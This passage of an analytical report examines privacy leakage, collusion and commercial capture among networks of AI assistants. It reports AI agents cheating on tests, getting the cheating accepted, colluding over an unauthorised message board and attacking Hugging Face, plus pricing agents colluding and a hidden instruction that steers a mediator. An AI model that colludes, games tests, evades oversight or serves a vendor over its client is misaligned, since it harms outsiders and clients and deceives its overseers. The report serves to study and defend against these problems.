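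Most of the manipulation that got through came from insurance agents offering genuine products that the client didn't need, because the form removed their sales talk but not the offers themselves. False values pass just as easily, so the man's assistant can report an invented diary in the correct format. Several coarse facts can also identify someone when put together, as the four answers did among 10,000 members.

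Fixed forms suit tasks with a predictable vocabulary, such as arranging a call, for which ten values are enough. Two assistants can't use any fixed form to explore whether their clients would enjoy a week together.

### MNC: one purpose, one recipient and limits on later use

A separate checker can decide which facts an assistant discloses, to whom and for what purpose. In *MNC* (short for "minimum-necessary communication"), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a checker that also restricts what happens to a fact after it is disclosed.

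Every disclosure comes with a contract that states the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the information remains valid, where the recipient may send it and whether anyone may store it. For the call, the contract would name scheduling as the purpose and the man's assistant as the recipient. It would permit only the chosen slot, expire after one exchange, and forbid forwarding and storage.

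The application then prepares several possible answers. These might be the full explanation, the same explanation without the medical reason, a statement that a certain slot is feasible, and a single chosen slot. The checker discards any that break the contract or that don't tell the recipient enough to finish the task. From the rest it releases

*d*\* = arg min *R*(*d*; *H*, *Z*),

which means the answer *d* with the lowest estimated risk *R*, given the earlier disclosures *H* and the public context *Z*. Here that would be the single slot.

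A second version of MNC keeps a running total of the risk and refuses any answer that would push the total over a set limit. This restricts what someone can learn by repeatedly asking for another time. A third version can also pass the private calculation to a trusted broker when no answer is safe to release. If no broker is available, it declines or asks the user.

Xu and colleagues ran 200 negotiation scenarios from *MAGPIE* on each of three small open models. Five automated attackers tried to guess the secret, first from the public result alone, then also from the agents' internal messages, tool calls and stored notes. The table shows how much the internal material improved the most successful attacker's accuracy.

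| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sharing | 37.3% | 32.6 |
| Rewriting the message only | 32.5% | 6.3 |
| MNC, one contract at a time | 56.7% | 3.5 |
| MNC with a running budget | 47.3% | 2.6 |
| MNC with a budget and a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 |

Most of the protection at the moment of release comes from keeping the message short. An idealised method that sent only a brief result, without any contract, also held the attacker's gain to 3.5 points. The contract protects the message after release. In tests that kept the text the same and attempted forbidden uses of it, such as forwarding it or reading it after it had expired, rewriting alone allowed 99.9% of the attempts, while MNC allowed 0.4%. MNC still delivered 99.6% of legitimate messages.

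The large difference in completed tasks is puzzling, because the rewriting method was supposed to release the same short messages. It would be unwise to conclude that MNC makes assistants more capable.

The smallest budget tested cut the attacker's gain to 1.2 points, but the agents completed only 42.1% of tasks, and the system declined to answer in about a quarter of runs.

In a separate set of 400 cases, a bare result was often not enough because the recipient needed something derived from the private evidence. Unrestricted agents completed 86.5% of these tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of them. MNC with a single contract completed 68.4% and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. Adding the budget and the broker raised completion to 80.4% and lowered exposure to 1.6%. The broker handled about two in five cases.

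MNC assumes that the checker oversees every channel the information might take, which is realistic inside one company's system but not between strangers. In the earlier nut allergy example, a contract limited to the dinner would have stopped the host's assistant from telling the insurer, but only if that assistant ran under the same checker. If it ran on software the host controlled, nothing would enforce the contract. Somebody also has to write the contracts and the possible answers for every kind of task.

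### Mediators that return only the result

For the call, a mediator would receive both assistants' lists and return one slot that suits both clients, or report that there is none.

*A survey of privacy in multi-agent systems* (Such, Espinosa and García-Fornes, 2013) criticizes an earlier system of this kind, in which a broker checked that two agents' privacy policies were compatible and monitored what they exchanged. The broker had access to everything the agents told each other. It was also a bottleneck, and if it failed, the whole system failed.

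*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the mediator. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may give. In the simplest example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The model receives two whole numbers and may answer only "first" or "second". It must retain nothing between uses, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model and limits are in place. The paper acknowledges that this method's guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on the model's behavior rather than a mathematical proof.

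A mediator that arranges the call can return one of ten slots or none, which makes eleven possible answers. It can therefore reveal at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5, even if the man hides an instruction in his calendar and the model obeys it. But he can choose what those bits reveal, for example by instructing the model to return Monday morning if the woman's calendar mentions a hospital and Friday afternoon if it doesn't. The answer would be in the correct form and would still tell him which was true.

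The defence is to restrict the inputs too. If each side may send only ten free-or-busy marks, the man can't include an instruction, and the mediator never receives a medical reason that it could reveal. A few lines of ordinary software could then do the job. A language model is worth its risks when the inputs can't be that simple, for example when it has to judge whether two descriptions of a holiday are compatible.

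### Matching lists with cryptography

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items their lists share without showing each other the rest. It does not require a trusted mediator.

In one common method, each assistant scrambles its free slots with its own secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with a second key. If *h* is a number derived from a slot and *a* and *b* are the two keys, then (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ. The order of scrambling therefore makes no difference, and the assistants can find the slots on both lists by comparing the final codes. The keys are kept secret because there are only ten slots. With an ordinary public code, the man could encode all ten himself and see which ones appear on her list.

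The protocol hides only the slots that don't match. If the man falsely claims to be free in all ten, all her free slots match, and he learns them all in a single run. With a limit of five slots per run, he would need two runs. Even when both sides are honest, the protocol reveals every slot they have in common, though one would be enough. Secure multi-party computation, a more general technique, can reveal just one.

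Matching of this kind needs items that are the same, or nearly the same, on both lists. It can match "Tuesday afternoon" with "Tuesday afternoon", but it can't recognise that "intermediate" and "surfs fairly well" describe the same level. A language model can, but running one under encryption is extremely slow, so cryptography is currently practical for dates and prices but not for conversation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a method that takes about five minutes per token (roughly a short word) with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 20-token reply would take more than an hour and a half.

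### Protected hardware and deletion

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a digital fingerprint of the program together with a random number supplied by whoever is checking. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. Both assistants can therefore confirm that a mediator is running the agreed software before they send it anything, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Shumailov and colleagues add that a full check is practical only if the model and its software are open to inspection.

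Hardware of this kind keeps the operator out but doesn't control what the model's answers reveal. Duddu and He showed this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the task closest to matching two clients, each party submitted a private set of short texts, and the model was supposed to return only the categories that all the sets shared. Attackers used queries designed to make it reveal sensitive details from the texts. With hardware protection alone, the three models revealed such details in 100%, 99% and 49% of their answers.

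The researchers then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if necessary. Leakage under attack fell to between 2% and 4%. Two models matched the sets about as accurately as before, but the third's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking an answer took about 9 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29. This delay hardly matters for a call planned for next week.

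The true leakage may be higher than the tests measured. An automatic tool decided which details counted as sensitive, so the tests ignored anything it missed. The same model, Qwen3-8B, first checked the answers and then judged whether they had leaked a secret indirectly, so it may have overlooked the same hints twice.

An observer outside the sealed area can still learn something from its behaviour. Longer answers take longer to produce, which could reveal that the two clients share many free slots. Duddu and He therefore made every answer take the same time. In a registry of wishes, the operator might see which records the program reads. The researchers had it read every record in the same order for each query, which cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant one from 63% to 5%. The extra work grows with the size of the registry, and they consider the method impractical beyond 100,000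 records.

As a separate safeguard, Shumailov and colleagues want a model that can inspect private information, give its answer and retain nothing. Suppose the woman cancels the call an hour beforehand and the man wants to know whether she had a good reason. She could show her hospital letter to a mediator of this kind, which would reply "valid reason" and erase the letter. Nobody could later steal or subpoena the letter from the mediator. The man would still learn that her reason was serious enough to meet the mediator's standard, and he could remember that indefinitely.

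This forgetting is easier to specify than to guarantee. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that protected graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100 had no built-in way to ensure it, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again between uses. Their paper presents a design and does not measure how reliably a model forgets.

### When the assistant has to communicate

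A serious objection to relying on private computation at all is that it doesn't control what an assistant sends out. Hardware can hide a client's calendar from the company that runs the computer, but the assistant has to send something out to arrange a call, and from then on the client's privacy depends on the assistant's judgement. The assistant may send private facts to a search engine, a shop or another assistant while the hardware works perfectly. It also reads messages from strangers, any of whom could trick it into sending more. Whoever writes the assistant's instructions could also tell it to pass on more than the task requires, and the hardware would run those instructions just as securely.

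The best reply is to protect the program's output in the same way as its computation. If the sealed program can release only one of eleven answers, and both sides can verify this, the assistant's judgement no longer determines how much information gets out. Duddu and He's results support the objection, because the hardware alone failed under attack, and also the reply, because the controls on its answers removed most of the leakage.

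The reply is convincing for scheduling and other tasks with few possible results. It is much weaker when the assistant has to write freely, for example to ask a surf school which lessons suit a healing shoulder. It also doesn't address the point about instructions, because a signature from the processor proves which program ran, but the client still needs someone she trusts to tell her whether that program acts in her interest.

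### Carelessness and deception

Suppose the man doesn't want a call and only wants to find out whether the woman is ill. The table shows what each control achieves when an assistant discloses too much, and what happens when the man tries to deceive the assistant.

| Control | Against carelessness | Against a deceptive counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Prevent some leaks | Unreliable, because he can rephrase and repeat the question |
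| Free-or-busy marks without reasons | Keep the reason out of every message | Hold for the reason, but he can still work out the pattern |
| Fixed forms in both directions | Leave no room for extra detail | Hold for each answer, but need a limit on requests |
| MNC | Selects the least revealing answer that is sufficient | Restricts what he receives, but not what he does with it on his own computer |
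| Mediator that returns one slot | Hides both lists | Holds if the inputs are also in a fixed form |
| Private set intersection | Hides the slots that don't match | Fails if he claims to be free all week |
| Protected hardware alone | Doesn't stop the assistant from saying too much | Stops a prying operator, but not him |
| Deletion | Limits what a later break-in can expose | Has no effect on copies he has made |

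The controls that work against him don't depend on a model recognising his intentions. A sensible design for the call would keep the reason she is busy in her calendar and give a mediator ten free-or-busy marks from each side. The mediator would return one slot and allow two attempts. The man could then learn nothing about the physiotherapy itself, but he could still find out that she is busy on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons by claiming to be free only on Tuesday afternoon, then only on Thursday afternoon. The mediator could prevent this by requiring each side to offer at least five slots, but an honest man with only three free slots would then have to arrange the call himself.

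## Collusion between assistants

Assistants can keep every client's secrets and still use a network to harm someone. Suppose two people in the same town teach maths privately. Their assistants use a fixed form to exchange a single number each, the hourly fee their clients plan to charge next term. This reveals nothing about anyone's private life. But if the assistants settle on $60 an hour when competition would have brought the fee down to $45, every pupil's family pays $15 an hour too much.

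### What separates collusion from other conduct

Cooperation between assistants is collusion only if it harms someone to whom one of them owes a duty or whom the law protects. Most cooperation harms no such person, even when somebody loses by it. For example, if the assistants of the woman and the man at Gokarna arrange for the two to spend a week together, another surfer who had hoped to join her loses a companion, but neither assistant owed him a duty and no law protects him from that loss.

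Parallel behaviour can cause the same harm as collusion without any cooperation. Each tutor's assistant might read the other tutor's fee on a public noticeboard and independently conclude that matching it is most profitable. The families would still pay $60, but the assistants would have made no agreement that anyone could prohibit.

An assistant can be disloyal to its client without colluding with another assistant. If a woman's assistant recommends an expensive surf school because the assistant's vendor earns a commission there, the school's assistant may know nothing about it. A practical way to distinguish disloyalty from collusion is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if the other assistant had refused to take part. If so, only one assistant is at fault.

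Researchers define collusion in different ways, which affects what their experiments can prove. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". This excludes open price-fixing, which harms customers just as much. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) defines it broadly: learning algorithms collude whenever they produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to do so. That would include the tutors' assistants that only read the noticeboard. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) counts high prices as collusion only if rivals would punish a seller for cutting its price, making the cut unprofitable.

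### Clients, outsiders and the public

Assistants that collude may harm their own clients. For example, two assistants negotiating the price of a used surfboard might split the difference at once and each report that it bargained hard. At least one client would probably get a worse price than a determined assistant would have gotten.

Outsiders are easier to harm because they have no assistant in the exchange to object. They include job applicants and the customers of two tutors whose assistants collude. Suppose the assistants of five café owners tell each other which applicants have complained about unpaid overtime, and all five owners then reject those applicants. An applicant would see five separate rejections and have no reason to suspect a connection.

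Collusion between assistants sometimes costs the public money. Three builders' assistants could take turns submitting the lowest bid for a town's school repairs, with the other two deliberately bidding high each time. Each taxpayer would lose a few dollars, too little for any of them to investigate.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes a public Moltbook thread of 5 February that urged agents to stop building tools and start building cartels. The opening post proposed that a group of agents vote for each other's contributions and use the resulting reputation to launch a digital token. This would have harmed other users who took the votes as honest. The thread drew hundreds of comments within days. It isn't evidence that a cartel formed, and owners can dictate what their agents post on Moltbook.

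### The tutors, the tenants and the broken surfboard

The tutors' assistants collude even if neither promises anything. Once each knows the other tutor's fee for next term, it can keep its own client's fee at $60 without fear that the other will undercut it. Competition law protects the families from this kind of exchange. Making the assistants more loyal would not help, because both are already serving their clients loyally. Comparing only fees that the tutors had already published would be different, because any parent can do that.

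Suppose six tenants of one landlord have their assistants compare rents before negotiating new leases. The assistants find that similar flats rent for $1,400 to $1,700, and all six ask for $1,400. The landlord earns less, but this is legitimate cooperation because none of the assistants owes him a duty and the law does not generally protect landlords from tenants who compare rents. If one assistant revealed its client's rent without her permission, that would be leakage rather than collusion.

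The tenants' case shows two problems with the definition. First, the definition depends partly on the law, so the same conduct can be collusion in one country and not in another. Second, it can't be applied to a message by itself. If the assistants of six landlords compared the same rents in the same words, the tenants would be the victims and the exchange might well be illegal. An operator who wants to stop one exchange and permit the other has to know whom the assistants represent.

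In the third case, the man breaks the woman's surfboard and their assistants negotiate compensation. Both assistants come from the same vendor, which also runs an online shop. The assistants agree that he will buy her $300 of credit at the shop. Both clients would have preferred a $250 cash payment. Each assistant owes its client a duty, and the settlement leaves both clients worse off than an obvious alternative, so it meets the definition of collusion. Both assistants had to take part for the harm to occur, because either could have prevented it by asking its client about cash.

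Two assistants settling a dispute between their clients may collude without intending to. They may share training that favours the vendor's shop, and each may report in good faith that it reached a fair settlement. A definition of collusion that required intent would miss this case. Neither client is likely to notice the harm, since each sees only that the dispute ended quickly.

### When an agreement on prices holds

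Sellers who fix a price together have a reason to cheat. Suppose *n* tutors offer equally good lessons at the same cost, and families always choose the cheapest. At the agreed fee, the tutors together make a profit of *P* a week, so each makes *P*/*n*. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that a tutor expects next week. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the tutor might move away or otherwise lose her pupils.

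A tutor who keeps to the agreement can expect

(*P*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *P* / [*n*(1 − δ)].

A tutor who charges a dollar less attracts nearly all the pupils and makes almost *P* a week. Suppose the others notice after one week and then cut their fees to cost for good, which leaves nobody any profit. The cheat makes *P* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if 1/[*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or

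δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

If the others take *k* weeks to notice, the cheat makes *P*(1 + δ + … + δ*ᵏ*⁻¹), which equals *P*(1 − δ*ᵏ*)/(1 − δ). The agreement then holds if 1/*n* ≥ 1 − δ*ᵏ*, or

δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Suppose two tutors make $1,000 a week between them and the discount factor δ is 0.8. Keeping to the agreement is worth $500/(1 − 0.8) = $2,500 to each tutor. Cheating is worth about $3,360 if it goes undetected for five weeks, but only $1,000 if it is detected after one. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds.

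| Number of sellers | Noticed after 5 weeks | Noticed after 2 weeks | Noticed after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Faster exchange of information makes collusion easier. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement can hold between only two tutors if information is delayed by five weeks, but among ten if it is delayed by one week. Human tutors might take a term to learn that a rival has been giving discounts, while assistants that ask each other about fees every morning could find out the next day.

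Fast information also helps customers, because their assistants can find the cheapest tutor at once. This makes undercutting more profitable, and the formula already accounts for this. Families would do best on a network where they can see fees immediately and rival tutors can't, but a tutor's assistant could easily pose as a parent's.

The condition covers only whether an agreement can survive once sellers have reached it. At an interest rate of 5% a year and with no risk of losing the business, the weekly discount factor is about 0.999, and under the formula an agreement among more than 200 tutors could survive even with a five-week delay. Few people would expect 200 tutors to reach one, because they would have to find each other, choose a fee and believe that everyone else would keep to it. A directory and a message channel would help with all three. The formula also assumes that one tutor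 could teach every pupil in town. A real tutor has limited hours, so she gains less by undercutting her rivals, but they can also do less to punish her.

### Pricing experiments without messages

In late 2023 and early 2024, Fish and colleagues tested whether language models would collude on prices. Two agents based on GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. After each round, they saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not send messages and were not told that the rival was software. The only goal they were given was the highest long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, and rose further under the version that repeated the importance of profit than under the one that mentioned selling more by charging less.

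The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices, so concern about price wars was at least part of the cause of the high prices. They also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This lowers the discount factor, which in theory should weaken collusion, but the average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689).

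A client can't rule out this behaviour by asking the assistant about it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. They repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and got an average price of 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47 and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to make, and each withdrew from part of the market without exchanging messages or being told to withdraw. Lee explains in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that each model left the product its rival could make more cheaply. Specialising is partly sensible, but if each seller withdraws completely, the buyers of each product have only one seller.

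*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such outcomes break down. The sellers used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and again could not communicate and were not told to collude. Two sellers told to care about distant profits set prices 22% above the competitive level. Two sellers told to care only about immediate profit set prices at about the competitive level, and a mixed pair set them 10% above it. These results fit the theory better than those of Fish and colleagues, perhaps because Keppo and colleagues gave each agent a definite time horizon instead of a general preference for early profit.

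The number of sellers also mattered, though not quite as the formula suggests. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. When one of two sellers had less access to its competitor's past prices, prices were 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%. This last result is the most relevant to networks, because a channel for sellers' assistants to ask each other about prices would remove that difference in access.

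### What happened when sellers could talk

Agrawal and colleagues let the agents communicate. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. A lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, and the researchers treated the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. The sellers could send each other one message per round. Their instructions didn't suggest using the messages to collude.

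With messages, GPT-4.1 sellers made more attempts to coordinate, asked for more than $90 on average, and set asking prices that became more similar. The effect on trades was weak. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at about $451 compared with $613. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons. The buyers' agents were free to refuse, so the sellers probably lost some trades by holding out for a high price.

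A message from a chief executive who threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins had a larger effect, raising the average trade price to $96.26. Nobody had told the sellers to collude, but the threat gave them a strong reason to keep prices up. A warning that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the average price to $86.24 when there was no threat, but made almost no difference when there was one.

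This auction is the closest of these experiments to bargaining between clients' assistants, because both sides had agents. But the agents traded the same product repeatedly. Two assistants that negotiate once over a surfboard have no future rounds in which to reward or punish each other, so the repeated-game reasoning hardly applies to them.

### High prices without a cartel

Some of these high prices may not result from collusion in the strict sense. Tran and Yu tested directly for punishment. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by, say, 10%, and compared the rival's next moves with its moves in the original. A rival that only maximises its current profit would match between 29% and 44% of the cut. A response clearly above that range suggests that the rival is enforcing the high price.

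Of nine models tested on pricing without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cutting its price. It matched the cut almost exactly, although only two of its eight sessions had reached cartel-like prices. Most of the other models followed rules that ignored the market, such as staying close to the numbers used for prices in the prompt. Multiplying the currency by ten changed the apparent degree of collusion, which would not happen if the sellers were following a real strategy.

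Tran and Yu trained a very small model as a seller against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep prices high but never to punish undercutting. The same model learned to match price cuts when it was trained against a rival that undercut it. Pairs of either type of agent could earn the same cartel profits, but only the second type enforced the high prices, and it did so in only four of nine training runs.

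Families pay too much in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the tutors' assistants charge $60 because each would punish a cut by another, an operator might slow the exchange of fee information so that punishment comes too late to deter cuts. If they charge $60 because they misjudge the market, a tutor who cuts her fee will win pupils, and better software would solve the problem.

Evidence from real markets suggests that the danger isn't confined to simulations. Lee cites research by Assad and colleagues (2024) on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. These programs were not language models, and petrol stations can change prices many times a day. A tutor sets a fee once or twice a year, so her assistant has far fewer chances to learn how a rival reacts.

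### Shared intermediaries in competition law

Collusion is easiest for the law to deal with when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In 2016, as Addleshaw Goddard recounts, the British competition authority found that two companies selling posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to do it; the use of software did not change who was liable.

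A shared intermediary makes collusion harder to detect. Competitors may never contact each other but all take prices or rules from the same program, an arrangement lawyers call hub and spoke. In the 2016 Eturas case, Lithuanian travel agents used common booking software that capped the discounts they could offer. The EU's Court of Justice held that an agent could be liable if it knew about the cap and had not publicly distanced itself from it.

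The operator of an assistant network could create the same situation. Suppose it announces to every tutor's assistant that the directory will no longer list fees below $55. Under the reasoning in Eturas, a tutor who reads the notice and keeps using the directory may be taking part in price-fixing, even if she has never spoken to another tutor. If only her assistant read the notice, a court would have to decide whether the assistant's knowledge counts as hers.

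In the United States, courts have reached different conclusions about shared pricing software, and California and New York have restricted pricing algorithms in sensitive sectors such as rental housing. The best-known dispute concerns RealPage, whose pricing software landlords used. Keppo and colleagues say the Justice Department's case targeted the information sharing that made coordination possible. The landlords did roughly what the six tenants did, but on the other side of the market. In Britain and the EU, competition rules apply to businesses, including self-employed tutors but generally not people who rent a home to live in.

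### Who is liable when no human agreed to anything

Competition law usually requires an agreement or some contact between competitors. If two tutors' assistants raise fees only by watching each other's published prices, there may be no agreement or contact. The British competition authority wrote in 2021 that it was not yet clear whether it could object to such cases. Nobody might be liable, even though the families would be paying as much as under an illegal cartel.

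Once assistants send each other messages, Addleshaw Goddard thinks the people in charge of them could be responsible for failing to install safeguards. The firm calls this a novel step, but consistent with existing rules on competitors who exchange sensitive information. Under those rules, a business that receives a rival's plans has to distance itself publicly to avoid blame, which a tutor could do only if she knew her assistant had received them. This is a law firm's opinion from early 2026, not a ruling, but it suggests that sellers would face more legal risk on a network where assistants talk than when assistants only watch prices.

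Blame could fall on the client who benefited, the vendor whose model made the choice, or the operator whose channel carried the messages. The client is the easiest to hold responsible because she charged the fee, and US officials have shown little patience with the excuse that a machine decided. A senior Justice Department official said in a May 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a tutor who asked her assistant only to find a sensible fee has far less control over the outcome than the vendor.

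Lee's results raise another problem for courts that look for a ringleader. In his simulated markets, the model that set the highest opening price earned the least of the three that colluded, because its rivals settled a few cents below it and took more of the customers. A rule that punished the first to raise the price would miss the ones that profited most.

### The message board of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested on their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing.

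Most of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary under the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days working together to get their cheating accepted. OpenAI requested the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

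In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes another such incident. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left some 18,000 posts on a German wiki in mid-June, sharing answers and helping each other cheat on a different task.

The July incident meets the definition of collusion because the agents deceived the company they worked for and harmed another company, which the law protects from break-ins. But these agents had no separate clients and faced the same kind of test, so an agent lost nothing by sharing a useful discovery. By contrast, a tutor's assistant that helps another tutor's assistant may cause its own client to lose pupils.

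The incident is therefore weak evidence that assistants with different clients would conspire, but much better evidence against relying on isolation. Even if a network's rules forbid tutors' assistants to contact each other, the assistants might find another channel, such as a shared document or a public forum. In the July case, many agents used a channel that their developer had never meant them to have.

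### Whether variety among vendors and clients prevents collusion

Many people expect a real network to be safer than these experiments because its assistants would come from different vendors and serve clients with different goals. Unrelated models may fail to settle on a common price because they can't guess each other's next move as easily as two copies of one model can. Clients with opposed interests should also be unwilling to let their assistants make concessions.

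Lee tested the part about vendors by giving four sellers models from four companies. He used the cheapest version of each model, with as little reasoning as possible. The sellers could not communicate, and nobody told them to coordinate. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. In the table, a profit index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

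| Models behind the four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs with stable prices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

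Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude together came closer to monopoly profit than either did alone. The market with one model from each company looked much better for customers, but this result is not statistically reliable after correcting for the seven mixtures Lee compared. The GPT sellers had the lowest profits because their prices drifted far above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the low profits did not benefit customers.

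Other results also show that using assistants from different vendors gives little protection against collusion. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a large model with a smaller version produced a price increase of 21% instead of 22%, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Pairing a language model with Q-learning, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error, cut the increase to between 2% and 8%. Variety helps when the sellers differ in patience, information or basic method, but assistants from competing vendors may be alike in all of these.

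Even agents based on the same model don't always act together. Clark reports an experiment by Google DeepMind in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 maths problems and some discovered a flaw that let them cheat. Nine exploited it at once, five joined them after hesitating, and 24 refused to use it and either reported it or protested. The other 62 never noticed it. The objectors failed to stop the cheating, partly because nobody was reading their reports. An honest assistant among colluding ones would likewise need someone to read its reports.

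The argument that clients' opposed interests prevent collusion holds when the clients themselves would be the victims. If the woman is buying a surfboard from the man, she pays every extra dollar her assistant concedes, so she has reason to check the result. The argument fails when the victims are outsiders. The two tutors compete for pupils, but both would like higher fees. Their rivalry tempts each of them to cheat on a price agreement, but fast information removes much of the temptation because the other would soon find out. An assistant for the families could look for a cheaper tutor, but it would find none if all the tutors in town had joined the agreement.

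Opposed clients are also less protected when their assistants share a vendor, as in the dispute over the broken surfboard. The chance of this depends on how concentrated the market is. If three vendors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of clients, and people end up in disputes at random, the chance that both sides use the same vendor is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

With ten equal vendors, it would be 0.1. The woman can avoid the problem in a particular dispute by using an assistant from a different vendor than the man's, but only if she can learn from the network which vendor that is.

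## Commercial capture of the assistant and the network

An assistant is captured when its advice favours whoever pays the company behind it, as when it recommends a surf school because its vendor earns a commission. Capture of the network comes from its operator, which may sell places near the top of the directory, charge businesses for access to members, sell what it learns about members, or shut out assistants from rival vendors. Either can occur without the other. An unbiased assistant may still give bad advice if the directory it searches has paid rankings, and a captured assistant may do so even on a network whose operator takes no money from businesses.

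### How the money gets in

The simplest route is a commission, a payment to the vendor for each sale. The fee on Muse's transactions that Zuckerberg described to investors would be one. Even if every business pays the same percentage, the vendor earns more when clients spend more. At 5%, it earns $15 from a $300 surf course and $10 from a $200 one. If the rates differ, the vendor also gains by sending clients to the businesses that pay the highest rates.

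An operator can instead sell higher places in the directory. Most models in Microsoft's simulated market contacted only a few of the businesses they found. If the directory lists 40 surf schools and the woman's assistant questions only the first five, the school in sixth place is unlikely to get her business.

A default partner is harder to notice, because it requires no payment for individual recommendations. The vendor signs a yearly contract with one travel agency, and its assistants book through that agency unless the client says otherwise. Few clients will know they can choose another agency, so few will ask for one.

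Advertising can draw on the profiles that assistants exchange. The network's operator can infer from the woman's question about Gokarna that somebody will need a flight, a room and travel insurance in December. It can show her ads for all three without giving any advertiser her name. But if an insurer pays to reach people recovering from an operation and she clicks on its ad, the insurer learns that she is probably one of them. The man described his own plans only so that her assistant could judge the match, but the assistant's vendor might use them to advertise to him.

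These practices would matter less if clients could easily leave, but leaving gets harder as a network grows. Suppose one member in 100,000 would make a good companion for the woman, and each introduction to one is worth $100 to her. A network of a million members has about ten such people, worth $1,000 to her, while a rival with 50,000 members has an average of 0.5, worth $50. Fees and steering on the large network could cost her almost $950 and she would still be better off staying. The real figure is lower, because a tenth companion is worth less than a first, but the operator still has a lot of room to exploit her.

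### A recommendation that costs the client 8 and earns the vendor 10

Suppose the woman's assistant gives each surf school the score

*v* + λ*c*,

where *v* is the school's value to her, *c* is the commission it pays the vendor, and λ is the weight the assistant gives to the vendor's income. School A is worth 100 to her and pays nothing. School B is worth 92 and pays 10. A scores 100 whatever λ is, so the assistant recommends B once

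92 + 10λ > 100, or λ > 0.8.

She loses 8 and the vendor gains 10. If the vendor gave her 9 of its 10 as a discount, both would be better off than if she had chosen A. The commission harms her only because the vendor keeps it and presents B as the best school for her.

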